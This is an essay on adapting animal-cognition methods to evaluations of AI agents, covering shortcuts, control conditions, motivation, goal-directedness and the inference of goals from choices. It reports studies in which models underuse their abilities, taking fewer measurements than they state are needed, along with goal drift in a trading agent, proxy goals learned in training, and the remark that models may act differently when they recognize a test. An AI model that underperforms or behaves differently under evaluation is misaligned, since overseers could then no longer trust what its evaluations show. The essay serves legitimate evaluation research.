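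*Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations* (Rane et al., 2025) illustrates perceptual shortcuts with research on whether macaques can judge the number of items in a picture. If all the dots are the same size, four dots cover more area than three, so a monkey could compare the areas. If the experimenter makes the total area equal, the dots in the group of four are smaller, so the monkey could choose by dot size. The macaque researchers eventually used seven sets of pictures, including one in which dot size varied almost at random, so no single shortcut worked in all of them.

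Testing animals with novel stimuli shows whether they learned a general rule or memorized individual responses. In an early experiment that Rane and colleagues describe, chimpanzees saw a picture and then had to choose the matching one. They chose correctly more than 90% of the time, but further tests showed that they had learned 17 separate responses instead of a rule about matching. In a later study, pigeons trained with 24 pictures memorized the answers, while those trained with up to 768 learned the rule.

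An animal's first response to a new stimulus is the best evidence, because the stimulus is no longer new after that, but each animal gives only one such response per stimulus. If ten animals each guess once between two options, there is a 5.5% chance that at least eight will be right. Experimenters therefore need many animals, or many new stimuli for each animal.

The most direct remedy is a control in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, as with the trap close to one end of the tube. This conflict test distinguishes between two explanations of the same success. Melanie Mitchell describes an example with infants in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. In 2007, psychologists reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. A second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top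 only in the helping scene. When they moved the bouncing to the hindering scene, infants preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. When the climber bounced in both scenes, the infants showed no preference.

Controls can also be flawed. In 2015, the original study's lead researcher argued that changes to the scenes might have kept the infants from seeing that the climber was trying to get up the hill. A replication in 37 laboratories, published in 2024, found no significant preference for the helper, which is evidence against the original claim whatever role the bouncing played.

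### Morgan's canon

When two explanations fit the same behavior, psychologists have often relied on Conwy Lloyd Morgan's canon, which says that researchers should not attribute an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. By this standard, "push from the far end" is a better explanation of the capuchin's success than an understanding of traps, at least until another test distinguishes the two.

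Many philosophers reject Morgan's canon as a general rule, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It is often unclear which faculty is "higher", and either explanation can be the simpler one. In studies of whether chimpanzees understand what others see or know, for example, learned rules about behavior seem simpler than an understanding of other minds. But explaining all the results this way may take a new rule for each one, while a single ability could explain them all. Preferring lower explanations by default also makes researchers less likely to credit animals with abilities they lack, but more likely to overlook abilities they have.

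Some philosophers think Morgan's argument was that higher faculties evolve from lower ones and should therefore be rarer. That gives a reason to expect lower faculties in animals, but not in neural networks, which have no such ancestry. For a network, it is more useful to know what training rewarded and which features the network learns easily. Brown and Young's maze agents usually relied more on shape than on color, but the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on a yellow line relied more on color. Experimenters therefore have to measure which feature an agent relies on in each case.

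The canon is also little help in choosing between candidate goals, because neither "reach the coin" nor "reach the right-hand end" requires a higher faculty than the other. An experimenter can keep both candidates until a test distinguishes between them.

The encyclopedia describes an alternative called signature testing, in which researchers compare a subject's whole pattern of successes, errors and biases with what each explanation predicts. Hans would have passed a test based on accuracy alone, but he tapped 14 when asked for 3 plus 4, an error that a horse that could count should not have made.

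### Testing transitive inference in GPT-4o

Rane and colleagues recommend that AI researchers try to disprove their own explanations, vary the stimuli, study the types of failure, distinguish behavior from its mechanism, and adapt each test to its subject. They applied these principles to a study of transitive inference in GPT-4o, a language model that newer ones have since replaced. Transitive inference is the ability to conclude that A is greater than C when A is greater than B and B is greater than C.

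In the first experiment, the prompt gave the order of neighboring items in a list of seven, and the model had to compare pairs from the list. In the second, the model learned from feedback by choosing between two unrelated words and then reading whether its choice was correct. The first word in the list was always correct against the second, the second against the third, and so on. After ten trials with each of the six neighboring pairs, the model had to choose between words that had never appeared together.

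| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Short chains, such as A, B and C | 100% |
| Seven animals in their true order of size | 97% |
| Seven random strings | 92% |
| Seven animals in the reverse order of size | 78% |
| Seven unrelated words, learned from feedback | 40% |

When the animals are listed in the correct order, a model can answer questions about them from what it already knows, without using the list. Random strings remove this shortcut, and reversing the list makes the shortcut give wrong answers. A model that relied only on its knowledge of animals would have scored close to zero on the reversed list. GPT-4o scored 78%, so it mostly followed the stated order, although its knowledge probably interfered.

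The feedback test was designed to block another shortcut, counting how often each word was rewarded. This shortcut works for choosing between the first and last words in the chain, because the first is always correct in training and the last is always wrong. Each word in between is correct against one neighbor and wrong against the other, so counting rewards does not help with a pair such as the second and sixth words. GPT-4o learned the neighboring pairs within three to five trials each, but performed at about chance on new pairs.

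Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no general ability to make transitive inferences. The evidence does not support a conclusion that broad, because the feedback did not establish that the words formed an order. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, but paper does not beat scissors. The model may have been able to make the inference but not treated the words as ordered. The result does show that success on the stated lists was a poor predictor of performance on this task, which animals including pigeons and macaques have solved. The animals' success is also open to interpretation, since researchers have explained it both by logical rules and by simple reward learning.

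Mitchell's group looked for shortcuts by asking models to explain their answers. The models had to work out a rule from pairs of colored grids and apply it to a new grid. A text version represented each color by a number. When the models, including OpenAI's o3, produced the correct grid, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the models' unintended rules relied on the values of the numbers, although the numbers were arbitrary labels and the people saw only colors.

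A model may not have used the rule it stated, but here the stated rule almost always matched the grid the model produced, even when both were wrong. Counting correct grids therefore overestimated how often the models had found the intended idea. When Mitchell's group presented the grids as images, this count also missed some cases in which the models stated the right rule but failed to apply it because they misjudged the size of the grid.

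### CheeseBench

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turns nine rodent tests into text games for language models. They include several mazes, a box with levers, and a box in which a signal warns of a shock. The model sees a map made of characters and can move forward, turn left, turn right or stay still. The prompt tells it to maximize reward and offers general advice, such as repeating actions that bring reward, but does not explain the task.

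| Subject | Average success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 13 models | 86.7% |
| Rodent reference | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best open-weight model | 68.0% |
| Random actions | 38.0% |

The best model scored higher than the rodent estimate, which suggests that it learns such tasks better than a rodent, but the estimate is rough. Bugaud used published learning curves, which tracked measures such as path length or number of errors, to estimate how often a trained animal would pass each test. The 70% estimate for the shock-avoidance task comes from rats that had exercised on a treadmill, while sedentary rats reached about 53%. Bugaud describes the estimates as order-of-magnitude reference points.

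CheeseBench's version of the Morris water maze contains an obvious shortcut. In the laboratory, a rodent swims in a circular pool until it finds a platform hidden below the surface. Over several trials, it learns the platform's position from landmarks around the pool. CheeseBench's map shows the platform as a symbol. Bugaud wrote a short program that located the symbol and calculated a path to it, and the program succeeded every time. A language model could do the same without remembering anything from earlier trials. The star maze also has a visible goal marker.

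An improved version could leave the platform off the map. A conflict version could print the symbol where there is no platform. An agent that had learned the platform's position should ignore the symbol after some experience, while one that only read the map would keep going to the marked location.

The scoring also favors the models. Each model attempted each task with three kinds of map, and only its best result counted, so luck could raise the score. If a model made ten attempts with each map, as most of the leading proprietary models did, and had a 50% chance of success every time, its best result would average about 63%. Bugaud reports that using only the standard overhead map lowers the models' averages by about 5 to 15 percentage points. That would put Opus 4.7 between about 72% and 82%, a range that includes the rodent figure. Even the published lead is only seven successes in 90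 attempts.

The interface also made a large difference. Bugaud varied the settings for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and got scores from 20% to 57%. The model scored 57% when its prompt included only the last observation and action, and 27% when it included the last ten. It scored 20% when it had to choose 16 actions at a time. Part of this range is noise, because the model scored 31% in one set of runs with the default settings and 46% and 47% in two others. Bugaud concludes that the benchmark measures a model together with its interface.

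The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Opus 4.7 collected all the food in every attempt at an eight-arm maze, while the best open-weight model did so in only 10% of attempts. On the shock-avoidance task, however, most of the leading proprietary models scored between 10% and 40%, while the open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 95%. Bugaud suggests that the proprietary models may be slower to act when rewards are unreliable. If so, their low scores do not show that they cannot learn what the signal means.

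### Tests that a model may have read about

A language model has probably been trained on text about the water maze. Its training text may include descriptions of a test, the questions with their answers, and the results that people or animals usually produce. The model can then give the expected response because it has learned how such a text continues. This confound does not arise with animals, because they have never read about the tests.

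Schulz and Scheuber examine an experiment in which GPT-4 filled out an anxiety questionnaire. Its anxiety score rose after it read about a traumatic event and fell partway after it read a relaxation exercise. The original researchers attributed the fall to the exercise. But people would also be expected to answer this way after reading such texts, and GPT-4 had learned from a great deal of writing about people.

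Schulz and Scheuber propose asking other language models to forecast the result. The procedure has four main steps:

1. Choose at least two forecasting models from developers other than the tested model's, preferably including one trained before the study appeared.
2. Show them the text that the tested model read and tell them what the experiment will measure.
3. Ask them to predict the result for a person and for a language model, with several wordings of the question.
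4. Compare the forecasts with the results of repeated runs, using a margin of error chosen in advance.

If the forecasts match the result, researchers cannot tell from the experiment whether the model has the proposed state or is continuing familiar text, since a model with the state might respond the same way. If the forecasts miss a result that persists over repeated runs, researchers have reason to look inside the model, though the miss alone does not establish the cause.

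For the anxiety experiment, three models from other developers predicted the rise and the fall, and the approximate size of each. Schulz and Scheuber also reran the experiment on four newer models. The forecasts did not predict that the score would fall after a vacuum-cleaner manual, meant as a neutral control, as it had in the original experiment, but this fall did not recur in the new runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell more after the relaxation texts than any forecast had predicted, and this result recurred in repeated runs. Schulz and Scheuber recommend looking for a mechanism behind the larger fall, without treating it as evidence of anxiety.

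Researchers could also use forecasts in goal-drift experiments by showing other models a transcript in which a trading agent has bought low-emission stocks for 32 steps and now has to return to pursuing profit. If those models predict that the agent will keep buying low-emission stocks, then seeing it do so is weak evidence that it has adopted a new goal. The behavior may still matter to the fund's owner, whatever its cause. When the cause is training that changed the model's weights, it doesn't appear in a prompt that a forecasting model could read, so researchers need a told copy instead.

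For published tests, Schulz and Scheuber also recommend rewording items or writing new ones. If a model has memorized a particular question and its answer, changing the names and numbers should lower its score. But a model can also piece together an answer from many similar problems, which Mitchell calls approximate retrieval. Light rewording may not prevent this, so researchers sometimes have to change the structure of the problem.

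Mitchell and Martha Lewis tested people and GPT models on letter puzzles, such as what should happen to "pqrs" if "abc" changes to "abd". They then invented alphabets with some letters in a different order, or with symbols in place of letters, and gave the new order in the prompt. People solved these puzzles about as well as the originals, but the models did substantially worse. The human results show that the changes had not made the puzzles harder in general, so the models' lower scores suggest that their success with the ordinary alphabet depended partly on familiar sequences.

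## Motivation and built-in preferences

An animal can fail a test of something it has learned well because it doesn't want the reward, is afraid of the apparatus, or has a stronger tendency to do something else. Psychologists call these influences contextual variables because they change performance without changing what the animal has learned. An experimenter who overlooks them can wrongly conclude that a bird doesn't know where the food is, when the bird isn't looking for it because it has just eaten.

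### Hunger, fear and persistence

Extra motivation doesn't always help. A hungry animal has more reason to search for food after a reversal, but Loyant and colleagues note that in a test of inhibitory control, hunger may make it harder for the animal to stop itself from reaching straight for food. Company can also affect self-control. In one study they review, chimpanzees showed more self-control alone than beside another chimpanzee.

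Neophobia, the fear of new things, can keep an animal away from the apparatus. In a variant of the cylinder task, bolder zebrafish and guppies did better than timid ones, so a difference in boldness could look like a difference in inhibitory control. Persistence can also distort a score. If the score is the number of pecks at a clear wall, a persistent animal does worse than one that soon gives up, even if neither understands that the wall is solid.

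Soravia, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, tried to measure these influences in 38 wild southern pied babblers, ground-feeding birds of the Kalahari. Each bird took a color-learning test, a reversal test and a detour test with a mealworm behind a clear barrier. The researchers weighed the bird within four hours before each test and recorded how much food it found per minute of ordinary foraging. They also timed how long it took to touch the apparatus after coming within five meters, and how soon it came back for the next trial. On the detour test, they counted the trials a bird needed before it made six detours in a row without pecking the barrier. If a persistent bird pecked the barrier ten times in one trial, this therefore affected its score no more than a single peck would.

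None of these measures explained differences in the birds' overall performance. However, every bird approached the apparatus and ate the reward, so the sample included no birds too frightened or too full to take part. The analysis covered 32 birds, enough to detect moderate effects but not small ones. It also used a combined score for the three tests, so hunger could have helped on one test and hurt on another without changing the combined score.

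### The misbehavior of organisms

Sometimes an animal wants the reward and knows how to get it, but still does something else. The psychologists Keller and Marian Breland ran a business that trained animals for exhibits, television and advertising. Their paper *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961) describes failures they met while training more than 6,000 animals of 38 species.

One exhibit required a pig to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five coins for each food reward. At first the pig carried the coins quickly and neatly. Over weeks or months it slowed down. It dropped each coin, pushed it along the ground with its snout, tossed it in the air and dropped it again. Eventually the pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet. Pig after pig developed the same problem.

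A raccoon learned to put a single coin in a metal box, though it was reluctant to let go. When it had to deposit two coins for each reward, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. In a third exhibit, chickens had to peck a plastic capsule off a slide to earn food. They did this well while the capsules were stationary, but most began to grab and shake the capsules once they rolled toward them. About a fifth of the chickens never mastered the task because they kept dragging capsules into the cage and pounding them on the floor, which earned nothing.

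The Brelands called this pattern instinctive drift. Pigs root in the soil for food, raccoons rub and wash crayfish, and chickens break open seed pods and kill insects. In each case, the trained action gave way to something the species naturally does with food.

The Brelands first suspected that the pig wasn't hungry enough, but making it hungrier strengthened the rooting, and the pig no longer earned enough food for the day. Laziness doesn't explain the rooting either, because rooting took more effort than carrying. The pig had already shown that it could do the task, so it didn't lack the skill. The rooting also wasn't an ordinary habit, because a habit would have preserved the trained action.

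The pig's goal is harder to identify. It increasingly rooted instead of getting food quickly, as if rooting had become the goal. But hunger made it root more, so rooting may have been an inherited way of seeking food that didn't work with coins. Letting the pig eat all it wanted before offering it coins would help distinguish these explanations. If it then rooted much less, the rooting probably depended on wanting food.

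The Brelands chose their examples from many failures and used no control groups. Their article shows that drift can happen, but gives little idea of how common it is. It also shows that a test given soon after training can miss a competing tendency. The pigs would have passed in the first week, and the chickens with stationary capsules.

### Systematic variation

Contextual variables are especially troublesome when researchers compare species. Suppose rats pass a test and goldfish fail it. The fish may be unable to learn the task, or they may be less hungry. Researchers can't rule out the second possibility by making both species equally hungry, because they have no common scale for comparing a rat's hunger with a fish's.

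Bitterman (1975), in *The Comparative Analysis of Learning*, proposed systematic variation, which means varying such conditions instead of trying to equate them. If fish fail at every level of hunger and rats succeed at every level, hunger is unlikely to explain the difference. *Research Methods in Comparative Psychology* (Abramson, 2023) still teaches this method.

Bitterman's example is how long animals keep responding after rewards stop. Rats rewarded on a random half of trials usually keep responding longer than rats rewarded on every trial. African mouthbreeders, a kind of fish, showed the opposite pattern. To check whether hunger was responsible, researchers kept some of the fish moderately hungry and others much hungrier. In both groups, the fish rewarded on every trial kept responding longer, so hunger probably doesn't explain the difference from rats.

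That experiment varied one condition at two levels. Bitterman thought researchers had to consider combinations of conditions because conditions can interact, but five conditions with three levels each would require 3⁵ = 243 combinations. He suggested testing only a sample, but conceded that the sample might always be too small. A comparison between species also depends on how broad the evidence for the other species is. Extra training before a reversal sometimes helps rats reverse faster, but more often it doesn't, so two experiments in which it failed to help fish are weak evidence that the two species differ.

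A dispute over goldfish shows how the method can go wrong. Rats that had run for 256 food pellets slowed sharply when the reward dropped to 16, and became slower than rats that had always received 16. Goldfish that had swum for 40 worms kept swimming at the same speed when the reward dropped to four, although fish that had always received four swam more slowly. Bitterman concluded that rats expect a particular reward, while goldfish learn only to respond to a stimulus. If he was right, a goldfish would resemble the model-free learner, which stores the value of an action but not its outcome.

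Euan Macphail disputed this conclusion in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (1987). Rats, too, fail to slow down in a runway when the reward changes from a strong sugar solution to a weak one, and young rats show a clear effect with milk but only a marginal one with food pellets. The goldfish experiments may have used the wrong reward or the wrong measure.

Bitterman himself later found that goldfish can connect one stimulus with another. The fish first earned food by nosing targets that combined a line and a color, such as a horizontal line on red and a vertical line on green. They then learned which line brought food when no colors were present, and afterward which color did. They learned the correct color faster if it had appeared with the correct line. Macphail argued that animals able to form such connections should also be able to expect a reward. Bitterman still held the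 narrower claim that a fish's memory of a reward does not control its actions.

Macphail drew a much broader conclusion from cases like this one. His null hypothesis was that all vertebrates except humans are equally intelligent, and that contextual variables explain the differences in their scores. In *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985), he found no convincing evidence for either of two alternatives: that researchers had exaggerated the role of contextual variables, or that each species' learning is too specialized to compare with another's.

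Macphail's hypothesis is hard to refute because no finite set of variations can rule out every contextual variable. A defender can always suggest that another reward or apparatus would have let the fish succeed. Repeated failures therefore never quite show that a species can't do a task, though one success is enough to show that it can. Researchers still disagree about the hypothesis. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, accept that vertebrates have the same kinds of ability, but argue that some species need more favorable test conditions to show them. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue from research on birds that intelligence does differ between species.

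Another approach is to compare an animal's performance on two tasks that use the same rewards and responses. *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis* describes an experiment in which Thomas gave rats 300 five-trial problems, rewarding them for choosing the object that differed from the others. The rats soon did better than chance on the second trial of a new problem, when they could remember which object had just been rewarded, but never on the first, when they had to recognize the odd one. They were equally hungry on both trials and could evidently see the objects, so neither hunger nor eyesight explains their failure on the first. Thomas had trouble publishing this result, partly because it was negative. If other researchers have the same trouble, too few of the failures needed to test Macphail's hypothesis will be published.

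### What corresponds to motivation in an AI agent

An AI agent has no hunger, but other influences can affect its choices in a similar way.

| Influence on an animal | Closest equivalent in an agent | How an experimenter can vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | The sizes of rewards and penalties in training | Train copies with different sizes |
| A trainer's command | The instruction in the prompt | Reword or remove the instruction |
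| A habit of choosing one side | A bias toward one response, such as "up" or option A | Mirror the map or swap the labels |
| Instinct | An attraction left by earlier training | Replace the attractive object with a neutral one |

The first comparison is the weakest. An animal's hunger rises and falls within a day while its knowledge stays the same, but an agent with frozen weights has no equivalent of hunger that changes from one day to the next.

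Instructions also differ from hunger. Telling a language model to try harder may change its effort, but telling it to minimize emissions instead of maximizing profit changes its assigned goal. Experimenters should therefore vary an instruction's wording while keeping the requested outcome the same.

Brown and Young's maze agents kept their preference for blue objects and diamonds through a second stage of training that rewarded something else. Unlike an animal's built-in preferences, which evolved, such a preference comes from training, so developers can sometimes find its source by training another copy without the data they suspect caused it.

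### A language model and a useless key

Something like instinctive drift may occur in language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen et al., 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model saw a text map of the whole grid and chose one move at a time, with instructions to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible. In earlier trials with hidden squares, this model and the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking had needlessly retraced their steps and walked toward known dead ends, so hiding squares would have made it hard to tell whether poor moves came from a weak goal or weak ability.

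The researchers first put a locked door across the path and a key elsewhere in the grid. The agent collected the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every one of about 100 runs. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them. Of its moves that were not on a shortest path to the goal, 75% went toward the key.

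The 75% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often wrong moves would go toward the key by chance. That might be about half the time in an open grid, but it would be every time in a corridor whose only side branch leads to the key. Mistakes were also rare, since 97.2% of moves were optimal. Running the same grids without the key would show how many of the wrong moves the key caused.

Another experiment did include this control. Each grid had two equally short paths to the goal, one of which passed through a useless key, and was paired with a matching grid that had no key.

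| Measure | With key | Without key |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Moves on a shortest path | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Picked up the key | 67.3% | Not applicable |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that the key biased the agent toward its path. That is plausible, but they don't report how often the agent took the same path in the matching grids. A rate of 50% would mean the key had a clear effect, while 65% would mean it made almost no difference. Runs with and without the key shared only about 66% of the squares visited in either one, but the model chose its moves partly at random, so two runs on the same grid would also differ. With about 100 pairs, the gap of four percentage points in reaching the goal could easily be due to chance.

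The researchers suggest that the model may have learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. Another possible explanation is the prompt, in which the agent was told that keys unlock doors and that it had to pick up the key before opening one, even when the grid had no door. An agent that followed this advice too readily would behave in much the same way. Removing the advice, or replacing the key with a symbol described in the prompt as having no effect, would help separate the two explanations.

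To look for response biases, Arghal and colleagues transformed 300 ordinary grids in ways that preserved their difficulty. They reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, flipped it across its diagonal, and swapped the start and goal. None of these changes significantly affected the agent's success rate or the accuracy of its moves. This suggests the agent did not depend on a particular layout, but it is weaker evidence against a directional bias. If the agent were better at going right, rotation would make some grids easier and others harder, and the effects could cancel out across a random set. Comparing grids with the goal on the right to grids with the goal on the left would be a better test.

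### Measuring how fully a model uses its abilities

An agent can also perform poorly because it makes little effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its abilities and resources to achieve the goal it has been given, and they measure it by comparing three scores:

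goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score at full ability − random score)

A value of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allowed, so a model with weak abilities can still get a 1. A value of 0 means that the model did no better than it would by choosing at random.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimeters tall, and the model could measure a block as often as it liked. Every measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8-centimeter block that is 0.8 centimeters, but averaging 16 measurements reduces this to 0.2 centimeters, so a careful model should measure each block many times.

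In a separate task, the researchers tested how well a model could measure by asking it only to estimate one block's height. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks it judged tallest. Suppose this builder's towers average 17.4 centimeters and the model's average 16.8. Towers of two random blocks average 15 centimeters, so the model's towers are 1.8 centimeters taller than random and the builder's are 2.4 centimeters taller. The model's goal-directedness is 1.8 / 2.4, or 0.75.

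Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since superseded. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once and built a poor tower.

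This measure can give different results from ordinary scores. In one task, models had to plan two towers of similar height and then build them despite random disruptions. No model was perfect, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to what their separate abilities predicted. GPT-4o was better at the building step when that was its only task, but no better on the whole task, so it received a lower goal-directedness score.

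The researchers also tried to change one model's effort through the prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash built somewhat better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below the level predicted by its measuring ability, so weak encouragement in the prompt did not fully explain the shortfall.

The method assumes that small tasks require less motivation than large ones. When the rats succeeded on one task but failed on a harder one, Thomas instead attributed the failure to a lack of ability. Either explanation can be right. The rats needed no extra effort on the first trial, so low motivation is a poor explanation for their failure. The models stopped measuring when they could have continued, which is better evidence of low effort. But they might also have been bad at combining the steps of a long task. Everitt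 and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach.

A low score doesn't show what the model was pursuing instead of the assigned goal. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short or finish quickly. Everitt and colleagues compare such background goals to an animal's need to save energy. The CoinRun agent skillfully reached the other end of the level, but it would also score poorly if the assigned goal were the coin.

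### Measuring what a subject will pay

An effort test measures how hard a subject will work for an outcome. In the usual version, called a progressive-ratio task, each new reward requires more work than the last, and the experimenter records when the subject stops. An animal that presses a lever 200 times for sugar but only 20 for plain food probably values the sugar more.

Everitt and colleagues adapted the idea for language models. They asked each model to build a tower of 15 blocks, made the tower collapse partway through, and checked whether the model started again. They also counted how many times each model measured a single block, since each extra measurement adds less information than the last. The models ranked in roughly the same order on both tests as on the main measure, with a few exceptions among the Gemini models. But some weaker models got stuck repeating the same measurement,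 so a high count could reflect repetition instead of effort.

These tests measure effort toward one assigned goal. To compare candidate goals, an experimenter could make the agent choose between them at different costs:

1. Check that the agent can reach each candidate on its own at every distance in the test. In Arghal and colleagues' experiment, 97% of moves were optimal on 7-by-7 grids but only 79% on 15-by-15 grids, so a failure on a long route may be a capability failure.
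2. Put both candidates at the same distance, and end the trial when the agent reaches either one.
3. Lengthen the route to the one it prefers until it chooses the other half the time.
4. Repeat with the positions swapped, resetting the agent before each trial and giving no feedback.

Suppose an agent learned in training that each step reduces its reward by 0.1, and it now values a coin at 1 and a wall at 0.4. It should take up to six extra steps to reach the coin instead of the wall. The table compares this agent with two that follow simpler rules.

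| Extra steps to the coin | Weighs value against cost | Goes to the nearest object | Always goes to coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Coin | No preference | Coin |
| 3 | Coin | Wall | Coin |
| 6 | No preference | Wall | Coin |
| 9 | Wall | Wall | Coin |

An agent that always goes to coins could be reacting in a fixed way to the sight of a coin, even though it may look the most strongly motivated. The experimenter has to test whether it gives up once coins become hard enough to get, or whether devaluing the coin stops it.

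The same method could measure how strongly a useless key attracts a language model. The experimenter would place the key zero, two, four or eight steps off the shortest route, and place a neutral object in matching grids for comparison. If the agent collects the key more often than the neutral object only when the detour adds no steps, its preference for the key affects only its choice between equally short routes. If it still goes eight steps out of its way for the key, the preference is strong enough to compete with the assigned goal. Arghal and colleagues' results hint at a weak attraction, since the agent took the key in 67% of runs when it lay on a shortest path but in only 17% in the other experiment. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different grids.

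Extra steps deter a language model only if it follows the instruction to take as few as possible. The experimenter can check this by offering a short and a long route to the goal with no key on either. If the agent often takes the long one, the experimenter can learn little from its willingness to walk to a key.

An agent's choices may also depend on the wording of the prompt, the symbols on the map and, as CheeseBench showed, how much of the past the agent can see. Varying these conditions systematically is much easier with agents than with animals. Testing 243 combinations of conditions 100 times each takes 24,300 short trials, while Brown and Young ran almost 3 million. But a prompt can be worded in endless ways, so the objection to Bitterman's method applies to agents too. Language models may also act differently when they recognize a test. An experimenter can report the range of conditions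 in which an agent kept choosing the key, but can't assume that it would do the same outside that range.

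## Inferring a goal from choices

When an agent runs past a coin, the experimenter has seen a choice and wants to draw a conclusion about a goal. Six premises connect the two:

1. In training, the candidate goals called for the same behavior.
2. In the test, they call for different choices.
3. The agent perceives what has changed.
4. It can reach either outcome.
5. Nothing else about the test drives its choice.
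6. The test teaches it nothing.

If all six are true, the agent's choice is evidence for one candidate goal over the others on the list, but not against unlisted goals.

### Checking the premises

The first premise explains how a well-trained agent could have the wrong goal. An experimenter can check it by inspecting the training levels, and it doesn't have to be exactly true. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, then trained others with the cheese placed randomly in a region around that corner. The agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer reliably marked where the cheese was. It is therefore also worth testing goals that only nearly coincided in training.

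To check the second premise in a maze, the experimenter works out the best route for each goal and makes sure the routes differ. They can still overlap in individual levels. When Langosco and colleagues made an agent choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it sometimes had to cross the line to reach the gem. They excluded those cases and found that the agent chose the gem 89% of the time.

The third premise is harder to check, because an agent can miss a change in several ways. It may not see the coin, may not recognize it away from the wall, or may expect to find another one at the end of the level. If changing a cue changes the agent's behavior, the agent must have registered the cue, but if the behavior stays the same, the agent may have either missed the cue or ignored it.

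To support the fourth premise, the experimenter needs a control trial that demands the same skill whatever the agent's goal is. Good performance on ordinary levels isn't enough if reaching the coin in its new position requires a harder jump.

Nobody can check the fifth premise completely. Swapping sides, matching the lengths of routes and rewording prompts each rule out one influence, but an untested influence could always remain. The sixth premise is easy to satisfy for an agent with frozen weights and no memory, but harder for a language model because its earlier actions stay in its input.

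### A battery for CoinRun

Researchers could check most of these premises in CoinRun with four kinds of level. The agent's weights stay frozen, and each episode ends when the agent touches the coin or reaches the end of the level.

- **Conflict trial:** the coin is in a side chamber, which the agent can reach only by a series of jumps away from the route to the end.
- **Capability control:** the coin is back at the end, but the only way there leads through the same chamber and requires the same jumps.
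- **Perception control:** the coin is in plain view, one step off the route to the end, and no jumps are necessary.
- **Cost test:** the coin stays in view, but the experimenter makes the path to it longer and longer.

The table shows what four kinds of agent should do. An agent that has lost skill still pursues the coin but can't manage the jumps. An agent that hasn't noticed the change also pursues the coin, but acts as if the coin were still at the end.

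| Trial | Kept goal | Distorted goal | Lost skill | Unnoticed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Coin | End | Gets stuck or drifts to the end | End |
| Capability | Passes | Passes | Gets stuck | Passes |
| Perception | Coin | End | Coin | Coin |
| Cost | Coin at any distance | End at any distance | Coin at any distance | Coin at any distance |

The conflict trial alone can't distinguish a distorted goal from an unnoticed change, because the agent goes to the end in both cases. The perception control can. The cost test is for agents that don't fit clearly into one column. For example, an agent that mostly pursues the end but is weakly attracted to coins might take a coin one step away but ignore one ten steps away.

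The results could still be ambiguous, because an agent that recognizes coins only next to a wall would ignore a coin in plain view and so match the column for a distorted goal. The experimenter could add "coins beside walls" to the list of candidates and test it by building a short wall next to a coin halfway through the level.

### How much each result should count

A calculation with invented numbers shows how to combine the evidence. The experimenter starts with three explanations she considers equally likely: the agent kept its goal, has a distorted one, or cannot reach the coin. Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's probability by the chance of the observed result if that explanation is true, then rescales the products so they sum to 1.

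| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of going to the end | After the conflict trial | Chance of passing the capability control | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Distorted | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Incapable | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

With equal starting probabilities, the probability of a distorted goal is 0.9 / (0.05 + 0.9 + 0.3) = 0.72 after the agent goes to the end. Passing the capability control raises this to 0.89 by making incapability less likely. The control doesn't help distinguish a kept goal from a distorted one, because both kinds of agent should pass.

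The result depends on the starting probabilities. If the experimenter begins 80% confident that the agent kept its goal and gives the other two explanations 10% each, the final probability of a distorted goal is 66%.

The result depends even more on which explanations are listed. Suppose the experimenter adds the explanation that the agent did not notice the change, which predicts the same results in both trials as a distorted goal. If all four explanations start at a probability of 0.25, these two both end at 0.47. The earlier figure of 0.89 was high partly because the first list left out a serious alternative. The perception control, which places the coin in plain view, can separate the two. Suppose the agent has a 0.9 chance of ignoring the coin under a distorted goal, 0.05 under a kept goal and 0.1 under each of the other two explanations. If the agent ignores the coin, the probability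 of a distorted goal returns to 0.89.

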